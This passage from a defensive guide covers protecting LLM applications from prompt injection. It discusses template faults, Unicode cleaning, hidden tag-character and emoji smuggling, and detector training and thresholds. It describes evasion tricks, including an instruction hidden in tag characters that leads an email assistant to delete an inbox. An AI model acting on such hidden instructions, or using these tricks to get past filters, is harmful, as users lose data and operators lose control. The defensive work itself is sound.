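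In Lin and colleagues' example with Falcon, the correct token list ends in 37, the colon after the role label. With the stray space, it ends in 37 and 204. A person could easily overlook the difference on screen, but a program comparing the lists would detect it.

The test shouldn't reject all trailing whitespace. One of Hugging Face's example templates correctly ends with two newlines, and deleting them would create the kind of mismatch the test is meant to prevent. Checking only the last token isn't enough either. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that removing individual parts of a template changed unsafe-answer rates, but no single part explained the effect in all three model families it covered.

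The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check that runs throughout training. After every generation step, software rebuilds the conversation with the production template and confirms that the result exactly matches the text from training. The report warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a deployed model.

Applications that write the first words of the model's answer also need to be tested for a trailing space. A developer might start the answer with `The forecast is ` to control its format. That text goes at the end of the prompt, so the space after "is" is in the same sensitive position as the one in the study. Removing that space lets the model produce it as part of its next token.

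An engineer can check for padding faults by running a short prompt alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. The short prompt's next-token probabilities should match in both runs, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the model may be processing the padding as part of the prompt.

If the provider hosting a model doesn't reveal its template, the operator can only test the model's behaviour. The operator can send a fixed set of requests, some harmless and some that the model should refuse, and repeat each several times. Operators who can see the template should run this test too, because the model may still fail to refuse what it should even when the tokens match.

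Like filter tests, both kinds of template test need repeating after any change to the model, its tokenizer or the software that serves it. Lin and colleagues also tried models with templates written for other models, which could happen if an engineer replaced the model but forgot to change the template. Most of the models gave more unsafe answers, even without an extra space.

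## Cleaning text before the filter reads it

An engineer can correct a faulty template once, but customers and web pages keep supplying altered text. A cleaning program can undo many character changes before the filter classifies a message. The order of its steps matters, because one step can hide a problem from the next:

1. Decode the message into characters.
2. Remove or flag invisible characters that have no proper use where they appear.
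3. Make a copy for the filter and apply Unicode normalisation to it.
4. Use a table of look-alike characters to compare the copy's words with known attack words.
5. Rejoin letters that have spaces between them.
6. Score both the message and the cleaned copy.

Steps 1 and 2 change the message itself, so the language model also receives the cleaned text. Steps 3 to 5 change only the filter's copy, because they can damage text that an honest user needs the model to read correctly.

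### The filter has to judge what the model receives

A filter's verdict applies only to the text it read, so the verdict may be useless if the application gives the model a different version. The table compares two disguises, a visible word broken up by invisible characters and a message written entirely in invisible characters.

| Filter reads | Model receives | Broken-up word | Invisible message |
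|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Filter may miss it | Filter may miss it |
| Cleaned | Original | Filter can recognise it | Filter gets text without the message, but the model gets the message |
| Original | Cleaned | Filter may miss it, and cleaning then restores it for the model | Message never reaches the model |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | Filter can recognise it | Message never reaches the model |

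The second row describes the failure Mindgard found with emoji, where the filters' tokenizers in effect cleaned only the filters' copy of the text. The failure in the third row is easier to overlook. A keyword rule that blocks "weather" lets the word through if it has a zero-width space in the middle. If a later program deletes that space, the model receives the word the rule was meant to block.

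Giving the filter and the model the same cleaned text is safest, but only if the cleaning does no harm. If it does harm, the model should get the message as it stands after step 2, and the filter should score both that version and its own copy. No program should alter the message between the filter and the model.

### Why the steps come in this order

Decoding comes before cleaning because an encoded character is written as a series of other characters. In JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, the six characters `\u200b` stand for one zero-width space. A cleaning program that runs before the JSON decoder finds only a backslash, letters and digits, so it leaves them in place. The filter also has to decode as many times as the application does. In a web address, `%2577` decodes to `%77`, which decodes again to `w`.

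Some bytes don't decode to any character. Sivonen (2018) warns in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* that silently dropping them is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting a visible marker such as U+FFFD (�). Dropping them joins the text on either side, which can create a word that wasn't there when an earlier check ran.

A sender can also write a whole message in base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 or Morse code, as AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes. A filter can try to decode a copy of the message, but it should check that the result is readable, because an ordinary word like "Schedule" is also valid base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes.

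*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), the official specification, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents should always look and behave the same, such as é written as one code point (U+00E9) or as an e followed by a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301). Compatibility equivalents represent the same abstract character but may look different, such as a full-width letter and an ordinary one. The normalisation form NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds, which makes it more useful for a filter.

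If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFKC can't combine them. A program that normalises first and then deletes the zero-width space is left with the two-part é, which a search for U+00E9 misses. Deleting the zero-width space before normalising avoids this. The problem arises because, as Whistler explains, joining two normalised strings can produce one that is no longer normalised. Deleting a character from the middle of a text joins its two halves in the same way.

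Some software uses a different order. The open-source library translit normalises first so that every later step works on stable input, and strips zero-width characters near the end, according to its documentation, *Normalize-First Canonicalization*. Unicode's own procedure for look-alikes also normalises first, but it normalises again at the end. Either order works if the program finishes by normalising. In either case, it is worth copying translit's practice of running the steps in a fixed order, whatever order the developer lists them in.

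Look-alike mapping has to run after NFKC because the two sometimes give different results. The old long s (ſ, U+017F) represents an s but looks like an f, so NFKC turns "ſun" into "sun", while Unicode's look-alike table would turn it into "fun". A developer's blog post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts 31 such conflicts. That is a small share of the table, but a filter that maps look-alikes first will convert those characters incorrectly.

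The program rejoins letters after NFKC normalisation because NFKC turns no-break spaces and most other unusual spaces into ordinary ones, so the rejoining rule has only one kind to look for. But this also makes a wide space between words the same as the narrow spaces between letters, so the program should record the positions of wide gaps before normalising. It should also rejoin letters before it reduces repeated spaces to one.

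### Six strings, code point by code point

The first four strings below all represent "rain", and the last two are legitimate uses of invisible characters.

| String | Code points (hexadecimal) | After NFKC | Further cleaning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width `ｒａｉｎ` | FF52 FF41 FF49 FF4E | `rain` | None |
| `rаin` with a Cyrillic а | 0072 0430 0069 006E | Unchanged | Map 0430 to 0061 |
| "rain" with a zero-width space | 0072 0061 200B 0069 006E | Unchanged | Remove 200B |
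| `r a i n` | 0072 0020 0061 0020 0069 0020 006E | Unchanged | Rejoin the letters |
| Persian for "a letter" | 0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC | Unchanged | None |
| Flag of England | 1F3F4 E0067 E0062 E0065 E006E E0067 E007F | Unchanged | None |

NFKC repairs only the first of the four strings, so a vendor that says its filter "normalises Unicode" may have done nothing about the other three. Spaced text and text with digits in place of letters are unaffected because they consist of ordinary ASCII characters, which no normalisation form changes.

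Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, describe a way to compare strings that look alike. A program converts each string into a "skeleton", and if two skeletons match, the strings are confusable. For text that runs only from left to right, the conversion has four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a base letter and combining accents (the form called NFD).
2. Remove characters that normally display nothing.
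3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group.
4. Apply NFD again.

If "rain" is written with a Cyrillic а followed by a zero-width space, its code points are 0072 0430 200B 0069 006E. The second step removes 200B, the third replaces 0430 with 0061, and the result matches the skeleton of plain "rain".

A skeleton is meant for comparison and is often unreadable. A lower-case L represents the look-alike group that contains the digit 1, so "Gate 11" becomes "Gate ll". Davis and Suignard compare skeletons to hash codes and say they are not intended for display. A filter can compare each word's skeleton with the skeletons of words on its list, but a detector trained on ordinary English shouldn't receive skeletons as input. It needs a mapping that changes less of the text, such as one that replaces a Cyrillic letter only when the rest of the word is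 Latin.

NFKC and the look-alike table overlap a good deal. Another post on the same blog, *confusable detection without nfkc*, counts about 1,400 single characters that the table maps to Latin letters. NFKC handles about 766 of them. Excluding the conflicts as well leaves about 613 that only the look-alike table catches.

The table needs regular updates. The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to it for version 18.0. Skeletons from different versions may not match, so an operator who stores skeletons of blocked words has to recompute them after each update. NFKC is easier to maintain because the Consortium guarantees that the result for existing characters will never change.

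### What cleaning can damage

Deleting every invisible character can change what a text means, as the Persian string shows. U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, stops two letters from connecting. Davis and Suignard explain that removing it changes the word's meaning from "a letter" to "names". Several Indian scripts also need joiners, and removing joiners splits multi-part emoji into separate symbols. In Thai, Khmer and Myanmar, zero-width spaces mark possible word or line breaks in text that has no visible spaces, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, so deleting them loses that information.

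The surrounding letters can often show whether a non-joiner is used properly. Davis and Suignard allow one between two letters that would otherwise join, as in Persian. Latin letters don't join, so a non-joiner in the middle of "rain" fails the test. However, Davis and Suignard wrote these rules for identifiers such as user names and domain names. Ordinary prose may contain harmless exceptions, so failing the test is a better reason to flag a message than to block it.

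NFKC can change what a text means. It turns "10²" into "102" and "2¼ hours" into "21⁄4 hours". Whistler warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. The model therefore shouldn't receive the NFKC copy, even though it would be simpler for the filter and the model to read the same text.

Mixed scripts are weak evidence of an attack. To test a string, Davis and Suignard list the scripts that each character belongs to and look for one that all the characters share. The string `rаin` counts as mixed because the r is Latin and the а is Cyrillic, so they share no script. But "Tシャツ", the ordinary Japanese word for a T-shirt, also counts as mixed, as do many product names. The test also misses words written entirely in Cyrillic letters that look Latin, such as Davis and Suignard's example, which looks like "scope".

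The filter should run this test on each word separately. A customer who writes a Greek hotel name in an English sentence mixes two scripts, but each word uses only one.

Rejoining letters can go wrong in tables and code. A row of answers such as `N N Y N` becomes `NNYN`, and a list of seats `A B C D` becomes `ABCD`. German and Russian writers sometimes use wider letter spacing for emphasis, which someone may imitate in plain text by typing spaces between letters. Removing spaces from code is worse, because indentation can determine what a Python program does. If the rejoined text stays in the filter's copy, these changes don't affect the model's answer, but they can still cause false alarms.

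A cautious rule would join only runs of four or more single letters. It could then use a dictionary to find likely word boundaries, and keep both readings if two are about equally probable. The rule would miss words broken into larger pieces, such as `wea ther`. Joining every pair of fragments that forms a word would catch these, but it would also change phrases like "to get her", so the tester should measure both versions on harmless messages.

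For an assistant used mainly in English, these are reasonable defaults:

| Characters | Message the model receives | Filter's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters in a valid flag | Leave | Leave |
| Other tag characters | Remove and flag | Decode and score separately |
| Joiners in emoji, Persian or Indian scripts | Leave | Leave |
| Joiners or zero-width spaces between Latin letters | Remove and flag | Already removed |
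| Zero-width spaces in Thai, Khmer or Myanmar | Leave | Leave |
| Full-width letters and unusual spaces | Leave | Apply NFKC |
| Look-alikes within a Latin word | Leave and flag | Map for comparison |
| Spaced letters | Leave | Rejoin |

"Flag" here means recording the finding and passing it to the filter as extra evidence. An operator can block a message on a flag alone if harmless messages in its own traffic almost never trigger one. The flag also keeps a record that the message contained hidden characters, which nobody can tell from the cleaned text.

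### Detecting hidden text

Tag characters are easy to decode because each one is an ASCII character with hexadecimal E0000 added to its code point. Subtracting E0000 from each of E0072 E0061 E0069 E006E gives 0072 0061 0069 006E, or "rain". A filter can recover a hidden message this way and score it like any other text. Decoding gives the operator more information than deletion alone because it distinguishes a hidden request to ignore instructions from a damaged flag emoji, which is much less alarming.

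The main legitimate use of tag characters is in certain flag emoji. The flag of England, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by tag characters that spell "gbeng" and a cancel tag. Unicode also once intended tag characters to mark the language of a text, but has deprecated that use. A program can therefore keep the tag characters in recognised flags and remove the rest.

Variation selectors require a different check because many ordinary emoji contain one. A red heart, for example, can be U+2764 followed by U+FE0F, which requests the colourful version. In March 2026 a Unicode working group proposed formal criteria for identifying misplaced invisible characters. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) defines a variation sequence as one suitable base character followed by one selector. A second selector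 in a row or a selector at the start of a line is therefore misplaced. A long message hidden in the selectors after a single emoji breaks this rule from the second selector onwards.

They also count a tag character as misplaced if it is outside a valid flag, and almost always do the same for an invisible character that repeats the one before it. The proposal cites cross-prompt injection, another name for indirect injection, as one reason for the change. It advises software to display misplaced characters as missing glyphs, the boxes that appear when a font lacks a character, instead of ignoring them. Draft release notes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) list new definitions and requirements for variation selectors.

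The proposed rule accepts a selector after an ordinary letter even if Unicode has defined no variant for that pair, because a later version might. A filter can be stricter and flag every pair missing from Unicode's published lists. Updating the filter's copy of those lists with each new Unicode version should keep false alarms low.

### How AI companies handle hidden text

Amazon has published an explanation of the problem and code to deal with it. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an email assistant that, when asked for a summary, deletes the inbox because the email contains an instruction in tag characters.

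AWS warns that removing tag characters once may not be enough in Java. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and deleting one complete character can join the loose halves of another. Similarly, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". AWS's Java code repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also removes loose halves. Python stores whole code points, so AWS's Python version needs only one pass. AWS acknowledges that both versions turn some flag emoji into plain black flags.

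The sample Java code shortens every code point to 16 bits before checking for unpaired surrogates, so it also deletes some rare Chinese characters, including those from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. The Python version doesn't have this fault. An operator who copies either version should first add an exception for valid flag emoji, then test it on ordinary messages in every language their customers use.

As an alternative, AWS suggests setting up "denied topics" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its filtering service. These block a message but don't clean it, and AWS advises customers to check for false positives. In the suggested settings, the five sample phrases meant to represent tag characters as surrogate pairs mistakenly represent variation selectors. The first, `\uDB40\uDD41`, is U+E0141, outside the tag range, which ends at U+E007F. The service may still catch tag characters, because it also uses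 the topic's definition and another set of samples, but a program that checks code point ranges is more predictable and easier to test.

The security company FireTail, which sells monitoring for such attacks, tested several assistants in January 2026 with text hidden in variation selectors. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* reports that the text affected Gemini and Grok, but not ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. Those four may have removed the characters, failed to decode them, or decoded them and declined to act, and the results don't show which. Only removing the characters would protect an operator who later changed to a more capable model.

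An operator that uses a model from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic should therefore do its own cleaning, whatever the provider does. It can test the cleaning by hiding the word "rain" in tag characters and recording the code points just before the application sends the prompt. Ordinary logs may not help because they can show the hidden text as only an emoji.

### Scoring both versions

The filter should normally score both the original text and the cleaned copy and use the higher score, because a mistake in cleaning could hide an attack that was obvious in the original.

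Scoring both the original and the cleaned version of a message raises the chance of a false positive. With a false-positive rate of 2% on each version and independent errors, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. In practice the rise should be much smaller, since cleaning leaves most messages unchanged and those need only one score. If cleaning changes 5% of 50,000 harmless messages a day, the filter scores 2,500 of them twice. Even if the second score wrongly flagged a further 4% of those, the operator would lose only 100 more messages a day.

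Before relying on the combined score, a tester should run the altered attacks and altered harmless texts through the whole procedure and compare the results with those from the detector alone.

### Rewriting the whole message

Some older defences change every message instead of looking for particular characters. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested two of these in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the message before the main model receives it. In retokenization, the tokenizer randomly skips some of its usual merges, so words break into smaller tokens.

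*SmoothLLM*, a 2023 paper by Robey and colleagues, describes a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each and runs the model on all of them. The defence then takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked and returns one of the answers that match the majority.

These researchers focused mainly on jailbreaks in which an automated search tunes a string of characters until the model complies. Small changes easily break such strings. For example, if a 50-character string fails when any character changes, and each character has a 10% chance of changing, the string survives intact in only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the copies.

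An attack in readable language is much harder to break this way. The model can usually understand a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong, and the defence depends on this, because otherwise it would ruin honest questions too. If p is the chance that an attack still works in one copy, the chance that it works in at least three of five is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Works in one copy | Wins a vote of five |
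|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

The vote amplifies the result that most of the copies give. It nearly eliminates brittle attacks, but an attack that survives the random changes 90% of the time becomes even more reliable. Random changes can also help an attacker, as Hughes and colleagues found when they varied the same request many times. A defence that changed only one copy, without a vote, would make some of those variations for the attacker.

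Retokenization has little effect on spaced text, which is already mostly single-letter tokens. Judging by Zhuo and colleagues' maths tests, it also does little to stop a capable model from reading an ordinary injection.

Paraphrasing is more promising against character changes because a good model will probably rewrite spaced text or look-alike characters in normal spelling, which a filter can then check. But the paraphrasing model also reads the attack and may follow it. It may also keep the attack's meaning, because it is designed to preserve meaning. For the travel assistant, it could change a booking reference or a date. Paraphrasing adds a model call to every message, and SmoothLLM adds one for each extra copy.

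Later work gives little reason to rely on any single defence from this period. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) summarises two studies of adaptive attackers. In one, attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published indirect-injection defences. In the other, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences. These figures cover several kinds of defence, so they don't measure how much protection paraphrasing or perturbation adds on its own.

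Specific cleaning rules are a better first choice than paraphrasing for spaces and look-alike or invisible characters. They run much faster than a model call and give the same result every time, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. Paraphrasing makes more sense as a second check on messages that the rules flag but can't decode, as long as the filter scores the paraphrase and the model receives either that paraphrase or nothing.

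## Training a detector and setting its threshold

Cleaning works on changes that a program can reverse, such as a zero-width space inside a Latin word. No short set of rules covers every misspelling, phonetic spelling and stray symbol, so developers also train detectors on altered text. This training can greatly raise recall on altered attacks, but it also changes which harmless messages the detector flags.

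### Making altered copies

A developer takes texts labelled as attack or harmless, uses a program to make copies with some characters changed, and gives each copy its original's label. The detector then has to learn to label a text the same way whether it contains "weather" or `w3ath3r`.

The training set needs altered copies of harmless texts as well as attacks, or the detector may learn to flag the change itself. The proportion of attacks among the altered texts matters for the same reason. If 80% of the training texts with a certain change are attacks, a detector that can't read such text at all will do best in training by giving all of it an 80% chance of being an attack.

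*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a filter trained on 464,092 texts in Russian and English, including 38,729 copies altered in eight ways. Where they could, the filter's developers paired each harmful text with a harmless one on a related subject, so that the subject alone would not reveal the label.

One version missed only 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but it flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. The developers then adjusted the share of harmful texts among the altered training copies for each type of change. Misses rose to 12.5% and false alarms fell to 26.2%. Six more rounds of added training data followed, and none reduced both error rates on altered text. The filter had 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so the developers can't tell whether better data or a larger model would help.

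### Keeping all copies of a text together

Developers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. If they assign altered copies at random, most test texts will have another version in the training set. In PIDS-Bench, about 77% of the main data is for training. If an original and two altered copies were assigned at random in that proportion, a text in the test set would have at least one other version in the training set about 95% of the time (1 − 0.23²). The detector could then get a high score by memorizing the unaltered words.

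Shire and Kim prevent this by putting each source text in the same set as all its paraphrases and altered copies. Searching for duplicates afterwards is a poor substitute. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that the filter missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps the training data. The search found only 0.07% overlap for an English translation of the same attacks, because it compared wording within one language. The developers acknowledge that it also can't find overlap disguised by character changes.

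### Testing changes that were not in training

Developers also have to keep some kinds of change out of training so that they can test the detector on changes it has not seen. When the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* developers removed wrong-layout text from the training data of an earlier version, the miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other changes was not enough for the filter to detect this one reliably.

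The final version's training and test sets each contain eight changes, and five are in both. The table gives the results for requests.

| Change in the test | Also in training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replacing characters | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
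| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The first row covers the original texts, before the developers altered them to make the other rows. Its false-positive rate of 5.3% is a fairer baseline than the 1.6% for the larger set of plain requests, because that set includes many other texts. The average false-positive rate on altered requests, 13.9%, is about 2.6 times the fairer baseline, rather than eight times.

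The three changes missing from training barely test how the filter handles unfamiliar character changes. Two affect only capitals, and the training data already included capitals in random positions. The third, informal rewriting, changes the wording as well as the characters. The test omits the other three training changes (zero-width characters, digits for letters and phonetic spelling). Neither the training nor the test includes text with a space between every letter.

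The training seems to have helped with familiar changes. On altered requests, the filter missed 13% of the harmful ones and flagged 13% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a general safety filter of the same size, missed 21% and flagged 12%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 15% and flagged only 5%, but took about 153 milliseconds per request instead of 14. The comparison may favour the new filter, because its developers wrote this test set and used it during development.

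The developers also kept 156 Russian attack requests aside until the filter was final. It missed 9.0% of them but caught all 22 prompt injections. With so few injections, the true miss rate for injections could be above 10%. The set has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure how often the filter flags them by mistake. The developers chose every change in advance and ran no tests with an adaptive attacker, although anyone can download the filter and look for text it misses.

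*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a small detector on three kinds of attack that differ from its training data. At its normal threshold, the detector caught all 60 requests with a garbled string attached, all 100 written in base64, and none of the 60 disguised with an elaborate structure. The base64 result depends partly on a decoder that runs before the detector. Of the three attacks, the garbled strings are most like a character change the detector hasn't seen, but they leave the original request readable, so they are a much easier test than spaced text.

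The amount of change matters as well as the kind. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a test that adds, on average, one invisible character for every 50 visible ones, or roughly one for every eight or nine English words, so most words stay whole. Recall on this test wouldn't predict recall on text with an invisible character after every letter. Good results on unfamiliar text and on heavily altered text are still scarce, and a buyer should ask a vendor for results on both.

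### Altered attacks in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same data. Two are fine-tuned encoder models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third is a much simpler classifier that gives a weight to each word and pair of words. They tested all three on 405 attacks that used look-alike characters, zero-width characters, or digits in place of letters. The training data included the same kinds of changes.

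DeBERTa caught 98.7% of the altered attacks, DistilBERT 98.8% and the word-based classifier 96.5%. The word-based classifier can't recognise a spelling it hasn't seen, so its high score suggests that the test was fairly easy. Most of the attacks probably kept enough ordinary words to be detected, or used altered spellings that also occurred in training. DeBERTa's result is therefore good evidence that a detector can learn familiar changes, but weak evidence about how it would handle text in which every word is altered.

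They also tested four detectors that other organisations had trained. The last column covers harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public collections.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Altered attacks caught | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 8.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 23.7% |
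| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 10.2% |

Three of the four detectors caught a larger share of the altered attacks than of the ordinary ones. The 405 altered attacks, out of 2,070 attacks in the test set, may include a higher proportion of the kinds these detectors recognise. Alteration itself probably didn't make attacks easier to detect. Because the mix of attacks may differ, Prompt Guard 2's drop of 4.5 points is only a rough estimate of how much alteration helps attacks evade it. The drop is small compared with the 63.1% of ordinary attacks that it missed.

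More of that weakness is probably due to a difference in definition, since Meta limited this version to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. In PIDS-Bench, only 29% of the attacks in the main data are direct orders to disregard earlier instructions. Another 24% invent a false context, 15% use role-play, and 13% try to extract protected information. The rest are encoded or hidden in the data that tools exchange. Some of the attacks that aren't direct orders also contain an explicit override, but many fall outside what Meta trained the detector to find.

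Shire and Kim say Prompt Guard 2 has a broader safety objective than prompt injection, which seems wrong because its definition of an attack is narrower than theirs. They ran it only at its default threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

Results from other tests of the same detector vary just as widely. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *prompt guard* lists a recall of 97.3% on Gandalf, a collection of attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. On a more mixed collection from the company deepset, the detector's F1 score was only 0.24. Before comparing recall figures, a buyer should read some of the attacks used in the tests and decide which ones the application needs to block.

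### False alarms on questions about security

At a threshold of 0.5, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged 1.24% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test set, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behavior. This is over-blocking, which means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack in vocabulary or form.

A developer who asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks has to use many of the same words as an attacker. The word-based classifier gave one such request an 85% chance of being an injection. Shire and Kim's baseline keyword filter had the same problem. It caught only 3.5% of the ordinary attacks but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

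Phrasing also affects how often harmless prompts are flagged. Among harmless prompts from public collections, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those that used constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. A travel customer might easily type "Act as a local guide and plan my weekend".

The 31.4% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim selected the 872 prompts by subject, to find out how the detector handles difficult cases. An operator can make a rough estimate by combining the two rates. If s is the share of harmless messages that resemble those prompts, then:

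overall false-positive rate = (1 − s) × 1.24% + s × 31.4%

The result is about 1.5% for a travel assistant with s = 1% and 16.3% for a help desk at a security company with s = 50%. These estimates still depend on whether the operator's other messages resemble the ordinary test set, whose harmless texts are mostly requests taken from public collections and paraphrased by a language model.

An application's subject matter can also cause errors. On text about programming, Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector caught only 43.5% of the attacks, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal passages.

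Developers often try to reduce over-blocking by adding difficult harmless examples to the training data. Shire and Kim wrote and added 419 security-related ones. DeBERTa's false-positive rate then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had also written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

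A vendor that tested only on its own examples could honestly report that it had nearly eliminated the problem. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the added examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts, so adding more of the same kind seems unlikely to help. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections. Those would better match real messages, and Kale and Vishwanath's results with probes suggest that adding them may work within applications whose text is in the training data.

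### Choosing the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold (its cut-off score, usually between 0 and 1) catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold for Protect AI v2 from 0.5 to 0.002, its recall on altered attacks rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, but its false-positive rate on all their harmless security prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which they calculate from recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attacks):

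F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, below the ordinary average of 0.75, because F1 gives more weight to the lower of the two scores.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1, in small steps, for each of their three detectors. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the harmless security prompts from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates on those prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

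A different threshold didn't solve the problem because most scores were close to 0 or 1. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, leaving only about 5% in between. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore removes hardly any false alarms. Rescaling the scores to make them better probabilities can't help either, because it keeps the texts in the same order.

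A threshold also has to be chosen for each trained version of a detector. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed about equally well at their own thresholds. An operator who updates the detector should not assume that the old threshold still suits it.

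A threshold that works well in a small test still needs checking on new text. In *Reflex-Guard*, lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 raised recall on the disguised, structured requests from 0% to 100%, with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless texts. But those attacks had an average score of only 0.05, so the new threshold was just low enough to catch them. Another 60 attacks might include several that score below 0.03.

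A sensible way to set the threshold is to start with the number of false alarms the application can tolerate. The operator collects harmless messages from real traffic, sets the threshold to keep false alarms within that limit, and then measures recall on plain and altered attacks. The final figures should come from a separate set of texts, because results on the texts used to choose the threshold will look slightly too good. If recall is too low at that threshold, the operator needs a better detector or another check.

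### When attacks are rare

Slightly more than half the texts in the PIDS-Bench test set are attacks. In most applications, attacks are a tiny share of the traffic, so a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. The example below assumes one million inputs, of which 0.1% are attacks, and a detector with 98% recall and the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate of 1.24%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
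|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | 12,388 | 986,612 | 999,000 |
| Total | 13,368 | 986,632 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 13,368 alarms are for real attacks, a precision of 7.3%. Shire and Kim's calculation for this mix gives 7.0%. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic, precision would be 43.1%, and at 10% it would be 89.3%. F1 also depends on the share of attacks. This detector's F1 is about 0.99 on the PIDS-Bench test set and would be about 0.14 on these million inputs.

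An operator that blocks everything the detector flags will block nearly 13 harmless messages for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable when a successful attack could empty someone's inbox, but it is harder to justify for a travel assistant that could at worst give a silly answer.

Human review takes a lot of time at this precision. A service that receives 50,000 messages a day would reach a million in 20 days, with about 670 alarms a day, of which 49 are real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 22 hours a day, or nearly three people's working days. Reviewers who see 13 false alarms for every attack may also start dismissing alarms too quickly. Review is more practical for text that can wait, such as a CV, than for a customer waiting for an answer about the weather.

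A second check can remove many of the false alarms if the operator blocks only the inputs that both checks flag. It runs only on the 1.3% of inputs that the first check flags, so it can be slower and use more compute than the first. The table compares two false-positive rates for the second check, assuming that it recognises 95% of the attacks it receives.

| | First check only | Second check flags 5% of harmless texts | Second check flags 30% of harmless texts |
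|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 980 | 931 | 931 |
| Harmless inputs blocked | 12,388 | 619 | 3,716 |
| Precision | 7.3% | 60% | 20% |

The last column may be more realistic. The only harmless texts that reach the second check are those the first detector wrongly flagged, and many of them will contain vocabulary or phrasing that also misleads other detectors. The operator should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on the first detector's false alarms, because measuring it on ordinary messages will probably give a figure that is too low.

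Blocking a text when either of two checks flags it catches more attacks but can also block more harmless text. Munirathinam added a detector for phrases similar to known attacks to a pattern-based tool. On deepset's collection, F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.38 with no new false alarms. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

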